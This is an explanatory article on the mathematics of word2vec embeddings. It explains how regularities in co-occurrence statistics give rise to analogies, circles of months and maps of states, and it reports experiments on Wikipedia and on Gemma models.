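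The series has no cubic term, which makes cutting it off after $x^2$ more accurate at small scores. At a score of 1, the error is only 0.005 on a true loss of 0.31. At a score of 3, the truncated series gives 0.32 when the true loss is 0.05, because it is a parabola that rises after $x=2$ while the true loss keeps falling.

Each score is a product of two embeddings, so a loss that is quadratic in the scores is quartic in the weights. The "quadratic" in "quadratic word embedding model" refers to the loss as a function of the scores.

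The next step is to complete the square. Let $p$ be how often the model sees a pair as real and $q$ how often it sees it as fake. Dropping the constant and doubling the rest, which changes nothing essential, leaves a loss for that pair of

$$p\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right) + q\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right) = \frac{p+q}{4}\left(x - \frac{2(p-q)}{p+q}\right)^2 + \text{const}.$$

The approximate loss is a squared error, and the fraction inside the brackets is the target. Word2vec's implementation also reweights pairs in various ways. If $\Psi^+_{ij}$ and $\Psi^-_{ij}$ are the weights on real and fake pairs, then $p=\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij}$ and $q=\Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j$, and the target matrix is

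$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij}-\Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij}+\Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j\right)} .$$

This is the excess of co-occurrence over chance, divided by the average of the two.

### How M* differs from PMI

When the two weights are equal, they cancel, and $M^\star$ depends only on $r = P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence. $M^\star$ equals $2(r-1)/(r+1)$, while PMI is $\log r$.

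| Observed ÷ chance ($r$) | $M^\star$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.1 | −1.64 | −2.30 |
| 1/3 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.61 |

$M^\star$ and PMI are related by $M^\star = 2\tanh(\mathrm{PMI}/2)$, so they rank all pairs in the same order. They nearly agree when co-occurrence is within a factor of three of chance. Karkada and colleagues show that the leading difference is $x^3/12$, where $x$ is the entry of $M^\star$. Farther from chance, PMI keeps growing in magnitude, but $M^\star$ levels off within ±2. These limits come from the parabola, which has its minimum at 2 for a real pair and −2 for a fake one.

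Boundedness matters because the entries largest in magnitude dominate a least-squares fit. Take one pair that occurs ten times as often as chance and another that occurs a thousand times less often than chance. Ignoring the rare pair adds $6.9^2 \approx 48$ to the squared error of a PMI factorization, nine times as much as ignoring the common one. For $M^\star$ the ratio is only 1.5. The PMI of rare pairs is also unreliable, since a second occurrence of a pair seen only once raises its PMI by 0.69. At $r=0.01$ the same extra occurrence changes $M^\star$ by 0.04. Karkada and colleagues blame the divergence of PMI for the poor embeddings that result from factorizing it directly.

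Word2vec doesn't have this problem, even though PMI minimizes its loss. For a pair that never occurs, moving the score from 0 to −2 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 per fake example, and moving it all the way to minus infinity would remove only the remaining 0.13. The gradient pushing the score further down is therefore weak, and the same embeddings also have to fit thousands of other pairs. Karkada and colleagues describe the loss basin as so wide and shallow that the unconstrained minimum lies very far from where training ends.

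### Making the weights equal

The loss of QWEM is a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac14\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\left(w_i\cdot w_j - M^\star_{ij}\right)^2 + \text{const}, \qquad G_{ij} = \Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij}+\Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j .$$

Without any reweighting, $G_{ij}$ varies enormously. If two words each make up 1% of the corpus and two others each make up one in 100,000, the common pair counts about a million times as much as the rare one (as long as both occur at about the chance rate). Finding the best low-rank fit under arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Karkada and colleagues therefore choose symmetric weights that make $G_{ij}$ the same for every pair. The simplest choice is

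$$\Psi^+_{ij}=\Psi^-_{ij}=\frac{1}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}.$$

With $G_{ij}=g$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \frac{g}{4}\left\lVert WW^\top - M^\star\right\rVert_F^2 + \text{const},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. This is the unweighted problem that the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem solves. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $M^\star$, $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are its eigenvectors and the first $d$ eigenvalues are not negative, the best embeddings of dimension $d$ are

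$$W = \left[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1,\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d\right],$$

up to a rotation. This theorem answers the question that Levy and Goldberg's result left open, though for QWEM instead of word2vec. It makes no assumptions about the text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) starts from the same formula and describes $d$ as the number of modes that the embeddings retain, with larger values bringing in progressively finer structure.

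A vocabulary of four equally common words shows what the formula does. Suppose that "senate" and "tax" occur together twice as often as chance, and so do "river" and "bay". Any pair that mixes the two topics occurs half as often as chance, and each word accompanies itself exactly as often as chance. Then

$$M^\star = \frac23\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1&-1\\1&0&-1&-1\\-1&-1&0&1\\-1&-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

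The largest eigenvalue is 2, and its eigenvector is proportional to $(1,1,-1,-1)$. With $d=1$, "senate" and "tax" both get the embedding 0.71, while "river" and "bay" both get −0.71. This number identifies each word's topic, although the only input was a table of how often words occur together.

Word2vec's software already goes partway toward the special weighting, which may look like the most artificial step. Before training, it randomly discards occurrences of frequent words. It keeps about 3% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the corpus, and all occurrences of a word that makes up one in 100,000. In the earlier example, this reduces the imbalance between the two pairs from a factor of a million to about a thousand. The software also draws fake words with probability proportional to $P_j^{3/4}$ instead of $P_j$, which flattens the frequencies further. (This makes the weights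 asymmetric, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.) Karkada and colleagues speculate that for language these manipulations do something similar to whitening, which earlier solutions of linear networks had to assume.

Their result extends to one other kind of weighting, in which each word has its own weight $g_i$ and a pair's weight is the product $g_ig_j$. The best embeddings again follow from an eigendecomposition, this time of $M^\star$ with its rows and columns rescaled. For weights that don't factor this way, neither the solution nor the course of training is known.

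### One mode at a time

Knowing the best embeddings doesn't tell us how training gets there. Under gradient flow, with a suitable unit of time, the embeddings follow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac12\left(M^\star - WW^\top\right)W .$$

As in the two-layer network, the modes don't interact if the embeddings start aligned with the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, and strong modes are learned first. The variance of the embeddings along mode $k$ rises to $\lambda_k$ along the same logistic curve, in a time of about $\tau_k = (1/\lambda_k)\ln(\lambda_k/s_k^2(0))$, where $s_k^2(0)$ is the starting variance.

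This formula also suggests why word2vec learns topics before specific associations. An eigenvalue depends on both how many words take part in a pattern and how strongly they are associated. If a topic has 500 words that co-occur with one another two-thirds more often than chance, every entry in its block of $M^\star$ is 0.5, so the block has an eigenvalue of $500\times0.5=250$. If two words occur together a hundred times as often as chance, like the halves of a fixed phrase, their entry is 1.96, which is nearly the maximum. But since only two words are involved, the eigenvalue is also 1.96. If both modes start at 0.0001, the topic takes 0.06 units of time to learn and the phrase takes 5, more than eighty times as long.

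Real training starts from random embeddings, not aligned ones. Karkada and colleagues argue that when the random values are small enough, this makes no difference. Since rotating all the embeddings leaves the scores unchanged, they pick coordinates in which the embeddings' components along the eigenvectors form a triangular matrix $R$. The diagonal entries of $R$ measure how far training has progressed on each mode, and an off-diagonal entry $R_{ij}$ measures how much the stronger mode $i$ is mixed with the weaker mode $j$. Keeping only the terms that should matter when the weights are small, they find

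$$2\frac{dR_{ij}}{dt} = \left(\lambda_j - R_{ii}^2 - 2R_{jj}^2\right)R_{ij}.$$

At first the mixing grows along with everything else. But once the stronger mode is complete, $R_{ii}^2$ equals $\lambda_i$, the bracket turns negative and the mixing dies away. The remaining question is how large it gets before then. They estimate its greatest squared size as

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\right)^{\lambda_j/\lambda_i}\sigma^{\,2(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)/\lambda_i},$$

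where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the initial weights. This goes to zero with $\sigma^2$ as long as the two eigenvalues differ, though how quickly it does so depends on the gap. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and $\sigma^2=0.0001$, the mixing peaks at about 0.001, which is negligible. With eigenvalues of 1.1 and 1, however, $\sigma^2$ has to be far below $4\times10^{-11}$ before the estimate becomes small. Modes of nearly equal strength, which are probably common in language, should therefore mix under any realistic starting conditions.

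This derivation is not yet a proof. Karkada and colleagues discard terms because they expect them to stay small, and they check that the solution they obtain is consistent with this. They conjecture that suitable bounds would make the argument rigorous, but leave that to future work. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves a related result, that overparameterized matrix factorization learns strong modes first from general small starting weights. Its theorem assumes that the product of the initial weight matrix with its own transpose is invertible. For word2vec that product is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with rank at most 200, so it has no inverse and the theorem does not apply.

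If the derivation holds, stopping training early has the same effect as using a smaller model. A 200-dimensional model that has completed only 50 modes contains the same embeddings as a fully trained 50-dimensional model.

### The Wikipedia experiment

To test this, Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional embeddings on their 2-billion-token Wikipedia corpus of 1.58 million articles, each at least 500 tokens long. The 10,000 words in the vocabulary account for 87% of those tokens. They trained word2vec with its usual engineering tricks and QWEM with the equalizing weights, adjusted because word2vec gives more weight to words that are close together in the window.

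For QWEM, the predicted growth of each mode reportedly showed excellent agreement with the measured growth, even in the constant factors, although training did not meet the prediction's assumptions. The prediction assumes vanishingly small initial weights, infinitely small steps and gradients computed over the whole corpus. Training used random batches of 100,000 pairs, ordinary step sizes and, in some runs, word2vec's standard, larger initial weights. The loss fell in steps as new modes appeared. Word2vec showed a similar progression, but its modes mixed mildly over time.

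They then scored the final embeddings on three standard tests. The Google analogy test checks whether analogies can be completed by adding a difference vector between embeddings. MEN and WordSim353 are lists of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and the score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the embeddings' inner products. The last three rows in this table come from factorizing the matrix directly, without training.

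| Embeddings | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| QWEM | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorized $M^\star$ | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorized positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorized PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity tests alone give little reason to prefer $M^\star$. The methods score about the same on them, except for raw PMI, which does badly on every test, and positive PMI does slightly better than $M^\star$ on WordSim353. The differences are much larger on analogies, where $M^\star$ comes within two percentage points of word2vec while positive PMI trails by seventeen.

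This also bears on Levy and Goldberg's conjecture about weighting. Factorizing $M^\star$ weights every cell of the table equally, as factorizing positive PMI does, yet it closes about nine-tenths of the gap to word2vec. In this experiment, the choice of target matrix mattered far more than the unequal weights. Unequal weights could still explain part of the remaining gap, or matter more with a larger vocabulary, where frequencies vary more.

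The theory also saves time. Building and factorizing $M^\star$ took about ten minutes, while training took about two hours on a home desktop with a consumer graphics card, or twelve hours for the runs in the table, which used a much lower learning rate. This shortcut does not scale easily to large vocabularies. A word pair that never occurs has an entry of −2, not zero, so nearly every cell of $M^\star$ has to be stored. At four bytes per cell, a vocabulary of 10,000 needs 400 megabytes, but one the size of Levy and Goldberg's would need about 144 gigabytes. A positive PMI matrix is mostly zeros, so it takes up much less space.

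### What the components mean

Two models can score equally well on a test even if their embeddings encode different features. To compare the features directly, Karkada and colleagues computed the principal components of each model's embeddings (the directions along which the embeddings vary most) and listed the words closest to each component.

The nearest neighbours of word2vec's strongest component included "jones", "scott" and "robinson". The second component's included "government", "council" and "national", and the third's included "adjacent", "located" and "built". Karkada and colleagues label these components biography, government and geography, all common subjects on Wikipedia. QWEM's first three components had very similar neighbours. Word2vec's eleventh component was about warfare, its twelfth about training and study, and its thirteenth about Britain and commerce. QWEM had close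 counterparts to all three, each ranked one place higher. Positive PMI's closest match to the component about training and study was about music, with neighbours "piano", "vocal" and "orchestra". Measured by the overlap between their directions, QWEM's first 60 components aligned very closely with word2vec's, while positive PMI's aligned less closely.

By the hundredth component, the word lists no longer make sense. Word2vec's includes "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", and QWEM's includes "doctor", "disc", "oregon" and "serial". The theory doesn't predict this, but it suggests a plausible reason. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the statistics can rotate their eigenvectors into one another, so a single component may be an arbitrary mix of several patterns. The space these components span can still be useful even if no single component is meaningful.

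The topic labels are the researchers' interpretations of short word lists, and no formal test supports them. The order also depends on the corpus. Names presumably come first because Wikipedia has so many biographies, and a collection of legal documents or recipes would give $M^\star$ different leading eigenvectors.

### What the approximations leave out

The theory assumes a truncated loss, equalizing weights, small initial weights, and gradient flow over the whole corpus. Karkada and colleagues regard the last two assumptions as technical conveniences that more work could relax or eliminate, and the theory's agreement with ordinary training supports this view. They describe the truncated loss and the equalizing weights as genuine approximations, which only the comparison with word2vec can justify.

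They also ran ablation tests without these two approximations, using a different corpus, model size and training settings. They take this as a sign that the theory isn't sensitive to such choices. According to their analysis, it is the weighting that produces the clean steps and independent modes. It lets the singular vectors separate early in training, whereas word2vec's never separate completely. The truncated loss has a practical drawback, as QWEM seemed more sensitive to large learning rates than word2vec. Cutting the rate by 90% for the last quarter of training helped considerably.

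Tied weights are a more fundamental restriction. If each word has a single vector, its score with itself is the squared length of that vector, which can't be negative. But many words rarely appear twice within a few words, so their diagonal entry in $M^\star$ should be negative. More generally, $WW^\top$ cannot reproduce any mode with a negative eigenvalue. In the four-word example, the three remaining eigenvalues are all −2/3, so even with extra dimensions the tied model would give each word a score of 0.5 with itself, when the target is 0.

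Karkada and colleagues reply that a tied model's inability to represent negative modes makes no difference at the sizes people use. For their corpus, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of $M^\star$ are zero or positive, so a model with 200 dimensions has far fewer dimensions than modes it can represent. This settles the matter for a tied model, but an untied one could use some of its 200 dimensions for negative modes, if those were among the strongest, by giving $w$ and $w'$ opposite signs. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) allows for negative modes by writing the scale of each component as $\sqrt{|\lambda_k|}$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. However, the derivation of the training dynamics covers only the tied case.

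The experiments are also fairly small, and Karkada and colleagues did not compare their results with other embedding methods such as GloVe. The small vocabulary retains only 53% of the analogy questions and excludes all rare words. Excluding rare words weakens the test somewhat, because their counts are small and noisy, and word2vec, PMI and $M^\star$ are most likely to differ on them.

The method extends beyond word2vec. Any loss that raises scores for real pairs and lowers them for random ones has a quadratic approximation, and completing the square gives a target matrix. Karkada and colleagues do this for SimCLR, which trains image networks to recognize two altered copies of the same picture. Earlier experiments found that SimCLR also learns in steps when it starts from small weights, and this calculation offers an explanation if the network behaves approximately linearly. Solving the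 dynamics exactly is harder for images than for words. Each case needs its own version of the equalizing weights, and inputs that are not one-hot may also need whitening.

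## Where do the analogies, circles and maps in word vectors come from?

Analogies, circles and maps in word vectors come from regular patterns in how often words occur together. The inner product of two embeddings approximates the words' entry in the matrix $M^\star$, so patterns in that matrix determine how the vectors are arranged. If words vary along independent attributes, such as gender and royalty, their vectors form the parallelograms used to solve analogies. If the co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space, the vectors form circles, curves and maps. Both patterns are simple enough to diagonalize by hand. Both geometries remain when researchers delete the word pairs that would seem to matter most.

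### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain analogies with an artificial language in which every word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes. Two attributes, royalty and gender, give four words: "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Write the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$ as $\alpha_i^k = \pm1$, and let $s_k$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly that attribute affects co-occurrence. If both values of every attribute are equally common, the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence is

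$$r_{ij} = \prod_{k=1}^{d}\left(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k\right).$$

Each attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence by $1+s_k$ if they share it and by $1-s_k$ if they differ on it. The factors multiply because the model assumes that attributes act independently.

Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender 0.4. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so they occur together $1.6\times0.6=0.96$ times as often as they would by chance. "King" and "woman" share neither, so they occur together $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ times as often as they would by chance. The four eigenvectors of the resulting four-by-four table are a constant vector, the royalty attribute, the gender attribute, and the product of the two attributes.

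The same holds for any number $d$ of attributes. The table is a Kronecker product of $d$ two-by-two matrices, one per attribute, so each of its entries is a product of one entry from each matrix. The matrix for attribute $k$ has eigenvectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalues 2 and $2s_k$. Taking the Kronecker product of one eigenvector from each matrix gives an eigenvector of the whole table, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. The eigenvector that uses $(1,-1)$ only for attribute $k$ therefore has eigenvalue $2^ds_k$, and the one that uses it only for attributes $k$ and $l$ has eigenvalue $2^ds_ks_l$.

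Embeddings that keep the constant, royalty and gender modes are

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| woman | 1 | −0.77 | 0.63 |
| king | 1 | 0.77 | −0.63 |
| queen | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

King minus queen and man minus woman both equal $(0,0,-1.26)$, so the four words form a parallelogram. Each coordinate depends on at most one attribute, which means that changing a word's gender always shifts its vector by the same amount in the same direction.

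### Why the logarithm helps

The fourth mode, the product of royalty and gender, breaks the parallelogram because it is −1 for "king" and +1 for "queen", but +1 for "man" and −1 for "woman". With this mode included, the two difference vectors become $(0,0,-1.26,-0.98)$ and $(0,0,-1.26,0.98)$, and the cosine of the angle between them drops from 1 to 0.25.

Factorizing PMI avoids the problem because the logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum:

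$$\log r_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\left(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k\right) = \text{const} + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k, \qquad \beta_k = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

No term mixes two attributes, so every eigenvector is a combination of single attributes and a constant, and analogies hold exactly whatever the strengths are. $M^\star$ is a bounded function of PMI and lets a little of the product back in. These are the eigenvalues for the four words:

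| Mode | Ratio $r$ | PMI | $M^\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.00 | −1.24 | −1.07 |
| Royalty | 2.40 | 2.77 | 2.51 |
| Gender | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.47 |
| Royalty × gender | 0.96 | 0 | 0.14 |

With $M^\star$, the cosine between the two difference vectors is 0.82, even when the embeddings include the product mode. (The constant mode cancels in any difference, so its sign doesn't matter here.)

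Korchinski and colleagues built the model to account for four observations about real embeddings. First, the leading eigenvectors already separate words by meaning. In the model, this happens because an attribute's eigenvalue is larger than that of any product containing it. Second, analogies improve as embeddings gain dimensions, then level off. A model that has learned royalty but not gender gives "king" and "queen" the same vector, so it can't distinguish them when completing an analogy. Once it has learned every attribute, more dimensions don't help. Third, taking the logarithm improves analogies because it removes the products. In the table of raw ratios, a product of two strong attributes can outrank a weak attribute. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give a product of 0.72, which outranks an attribute with a strength of 0.3. Fourth, analogies still work after the word pairs they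 are about are deleted.

On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, embeddings from the logarithm did consistently better than embeddings from the raw ratios on the standard test of 19,544 analogies in 13 families. Their accuracy levelled off at high dimension. The researchers added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, so that a pair that never occurs gets −4.6 instead of minus infinity.

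### Missing words and deleted pairs

No real language has a word for every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues therefore generated all 4,096 words for 12 attributes and kept a random 15% of them, which removes more than 97% of the entries in the co-occurrence matrix. They then added noise to the remaining entries. Analogies still worked very well once the embeddings had at least 12 dimensions. The attributes' eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of remaining words, so the attributes stand out from the noise as long as there are many more words than attributes. Korchinski and colleagues also extended the model to attributes with a neutral value, since a word like "table" has no gender. This adds a weak extra mode for each attribute and leaves the contrast between the two opposite values almost unchanged.

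The deletion result dates from 2020, when Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", for all the pairs in a relation, and found that the analogies still worked. In a model with eight attributes, there are 256 words and 128 pairs that differ only in gender, so deleting these pairs blanks 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. The gender eigenvalue also depends on all the other cells. It is of order 256, and the deletion can change it by at most order 16. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding cells for each family of analogies on Wikipedia, accuracy hardly fell.

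Other theories had already linked analogies to co-occurrence. One assumed that any context word distinguishes "king" from "queen" to the same extent as it distinguishes "man" from "woman". Analogies follow if this holds exactly and the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole PMI table. The theory doesn't predict how well analogies work in smaller models or which ones appear first. Another theory assumed that meanings are spread evenly in all directions, which would make the meaningful eigenvalues of PMI equal, but on Wikipedia they vary widely. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, the first theory's assumption follows from the independence of the attributes and holds exactly when there is no noise. The model also explains how many dimensions each analogy needs and why damage to the table affects analogies so little.

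### One shared signal plus noise

Real difference vectors are never exactly equal. Karkada and colleagues measured how much they vary in a 2025 paper on word2vec. For each relation, they took about 30 word pairs, such as "went" and "going", and computed the difference vector of each pair from the factorized $M^\star$. They stacked these $N$ vectors as the rows of a matrix $R$ and found the eigenvalues of $RR^\top$, the matrix of inner products between them. This matrix would have a single nonzero eigenvalue if all the vectors were equal, and a broad spread of eigenvalues, with none much larger than the rest, if they were unrelated.

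The result was a broad spread of eigenvalues with one far above the rest. A spiked random matrix, which arises when every vector is the sum of one shared vector and independent random noise, has the same spectrum. The shared part is essentially the average difference vector, which accounted for more than 90% of the top eigenvalue in every category of the analogy test. The fit is somewhat uncertain because the formula for the spectrum of pure noise applies to very large matrices, whereas these had about 30 rows. The researchers also adjusted one of the formula's parameters by hand and judged the match by eye.

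They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the largest eigenvalue divided by the average nonzero one:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(RR^\top)\,\operatorname{rank}(RR^\top)}{\operatorname{Tr}(RR^\top)}.$$

If the shared vector has squared length $m$ and each pair's noise has squared length $n$, spread over many dimensions, the ratio is roughly $(Nm+n)/(m+n)$. For $N=30$ pairs, it is about 20 when $n=m/2$, 11 when $n=2m$, and 4 when $n=9m$.

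Most of the signal is in a few strong modes. For past tenses and participles, many of these modes relate to history or change over time. As a model acquires them, $m$ grows and the ratio rises. Most later modes have little to do with the relation, so they add to $n$ but hardly to $m$, and the ratio falls. Training adds modes in the same order as enlarging the model does, so the ratio should also rise and fall during training. Relations with a higher peak generally scored better on analogies, though Karkada and colleagues call the peak only a coarse predictor.

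Analogy scores can still stay high while the ratio falls. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of questions for which the closest word is the right one. To complete "France is to Paris as Japan is to …", the test scales every vector to length one, computes Japan plus Paris minus France, and picks the nearest word other than the three in the question. Extra dimensions move this point farther from "Tokyo", but they also spread out the whole vocabulary, so fewer other words lie close to the point. If its distance from "Tokyo" grows from 0.5 to 0.8 while its distance from the nearest wrong answer grows from 0.6 to 1.1, the test picks "Tokyo" both times. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the parallelogram is exact.

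### The circle of months

Independent yes-or-no attributes do not describe the months of the year. Karkada and colleagues (2026) assume instead that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. March and May should then have the same entry in $M^\star$ as September and November. This property, called translation symmetry, held closely for the months on Wikipedia.

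It determines the eigenvectors completely. Number the months from 0 to 11, and let $c(h)$ be the entry for two months that are $h$ apart, counted around the year. Multiply the table by a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{11}c(m-n)\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{12} = \left(\sum_{h=0}^{11}c(h)\cos\frac{2\pi kh}{12}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}.$$

To get from left to right, substitute $h=m-n$ and expand the cosine. The terms containing a sine cancel, because $c$ is the same forwards and backwards in time. The wave comes out unchanged except for the factor in brackets, so it is an eigenvector and the factor is its eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue. If the slowest wave is the strongest, the first two coordinates of month $m$ are

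$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

which places the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order.

How round the circle looks depends on the other modes. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, as $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$, where $\Delta$ is measured in units of half a year. (They add up the contributions in both directions around the year, because "January" near "April" may refer to the January before or the one after.) With many evenly spaced words, the amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles is then, up to a common scale,

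$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

For $\sigma=1$, the first three amplitudes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the circle accounts for nearly 60% of the variance and the waves with two cycles for another 16%. These faster waves are the ripples that other researchers had noticed in language models. In three dimensions, the first of them bends the circle into a saddle shape.

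The word embeddings in these experiments came from factorizing $M^\star$ for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, without any training. The data depart from the theory in two ways. The entries of $M^\star$ that pair a month with itself do not follow the exponential. This adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, which changes the ratios between amplitudes but not the waves or their order. The derivation also assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative. Embeddings with separate word and context vectors depend on the eigenvalues' absolute values, whereas the researchers estimated $\sigma$ from $M^\star$ itself. They say this is why the theory usually misses the overall scale of the amplitudes, though it appears to get their relative sizes right.

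### Open curves for years, and maps of states

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are far apart. For an exponential fall-off along a line, every eigenvector $\phi$ satisfies the equation for a vibrating spring, $\phi''=-k^2\phi$, apart from a constant. The solutions are again sines and cosines, but conditions at the two ends of the time span now determine their frequencies, which are no longer whole multiples of one another. With time running from −1 to 1 and $\sigma=1$, the first three values of $k$ are about 2.0, 3.3 and 4.9, compared with $\pi$, $2\pi$ and $3\pi$ on the circle.

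The slowest wave separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open horseshoe. Other pairs of waves trace Lissajous curves, the looping paths of a point that oscillates at different rates in two directions. The years on Wikipedia followed the predicted curves, with small kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks. To test a closed loop, Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

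US states are scattered unevenly over two dimensions, so no formula gives the eigenvectors of a table based on the distances between them. The researchers built such a table, in which the entry for two states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors, or modes, vary slowly across the map. The embeddings of the 48 contiguous states had similar modes, but the researchers chose the exponential's two parameters by inspection and compared the maps visually.

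### Reading a date off a vector

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, fitted to predict some quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that such probes can predict years, latitudes and longitudes from the internal vectors of language models. If the coordinates are sine waves in the position $x$, the probe must approximate $x$ itself, a straight line, with a weighted sum of those waves. The best approximation is a Fourier series that includes only the available frequencies.

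In this series, the coefficient of the wave with $n$ cycles around a loop falls as $1/n$. Omitting every wave above frequency $R$ therefore leaves a squared error proportional to $\sum_{n>R}1/n^2$, or roughly $1/R$. If $r$ now stands for the number of components the probe can use, and $D$ for the number of dimensions of the underlying space, the components cover frequencies up to about $r^{1/D}$. The squared error therefore falls as $r^{-1/D}$. Halving it takes twice as many components for dates ($D=1$) and four times as many for places on a map ($D=2$).

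Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on the years from 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 randomly selected years and repeating this 100 times. Error on the training years fell at about that rate, but error on the remaining years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training examples. Regularization removes this familiar effect. The bound assumes a closed loop, so a span of years doesn't quite meet that assumption.

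### How closely larger models match

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the same geometry appears in a large language model, using Gemma 2 2B, Google's open two-billion-parameter model. They gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal vector at the last token. For the states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns a whole text into one vector. The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve with ripples, and the leading modes for the states varied slowly across the map.

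The researchers describe the agreement as excellent, but they judged it mainly by eye, comparing plots of the principal components and tables of inner products with the theoretical ones, and did not summarize the match in a single number for each model. Some features of the vectors had nothing to do with time or space. Gemma splits years into digits, so it gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar vectors. Its strongest mode for the states corresponded to names made of two tokens, such as "West Virginia", and the researchers left it out of the comparison. They also had to exclude "May" when computing the components of the months in the word embeddings, because the word has other meanings.

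The theory also does not explain how a transformer learns these vectors. It shows that the geometry is already present in the co-occurrence statistics, so a large model would not need attention or nonlinear layers to produce it. The experiment cannot show that Gemma learned the circle from those statistics, since training a model to predict text might lead it to represent the calendar for other reasons.

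### Deleting the months

The circle of months does not come only from how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance would give, which makes the months' block of $M^\star$ zero, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the deleted entries.

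Other words carry the same information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and that its frequency at time $t$ is proportional to $1+g(t-t_i)$, where $g$ is a bump centred on zero that averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields

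$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = 1+K(t_i-t_j),$$

where $K$ depends only on the difference between the two words' seasons. Translation symmetry now follows from the model and is no longer an assumption, and it applies to every seasonal word.

The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of these words. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, evenly spread over the year, and each pair's entry is 0.2 times the cosine of the angle between their seasons. The eigenvalue is then $1000\times0.1=100$. Blanking the months' own 12-by-12 block can change it by at most $12\times0.1=1.2$, so the eigenvectors and the months' positions barely move. This stability depends on compression, because a model with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the blanked cells.

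As a more direct test, the researchers factorized a small table containing only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, with the entries for pairs of months still blank. The months again came out in order. With 100 seasonal words the reconstruction was very good, and its error fell as one over the square root of the number of words added. With randomly chosen words, the error fell more slowly and remained larger. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order at all. These controls matter because the researchers chose the seasonal words for their strong association with particular months, so those words would be expected to carry information about the calendar.

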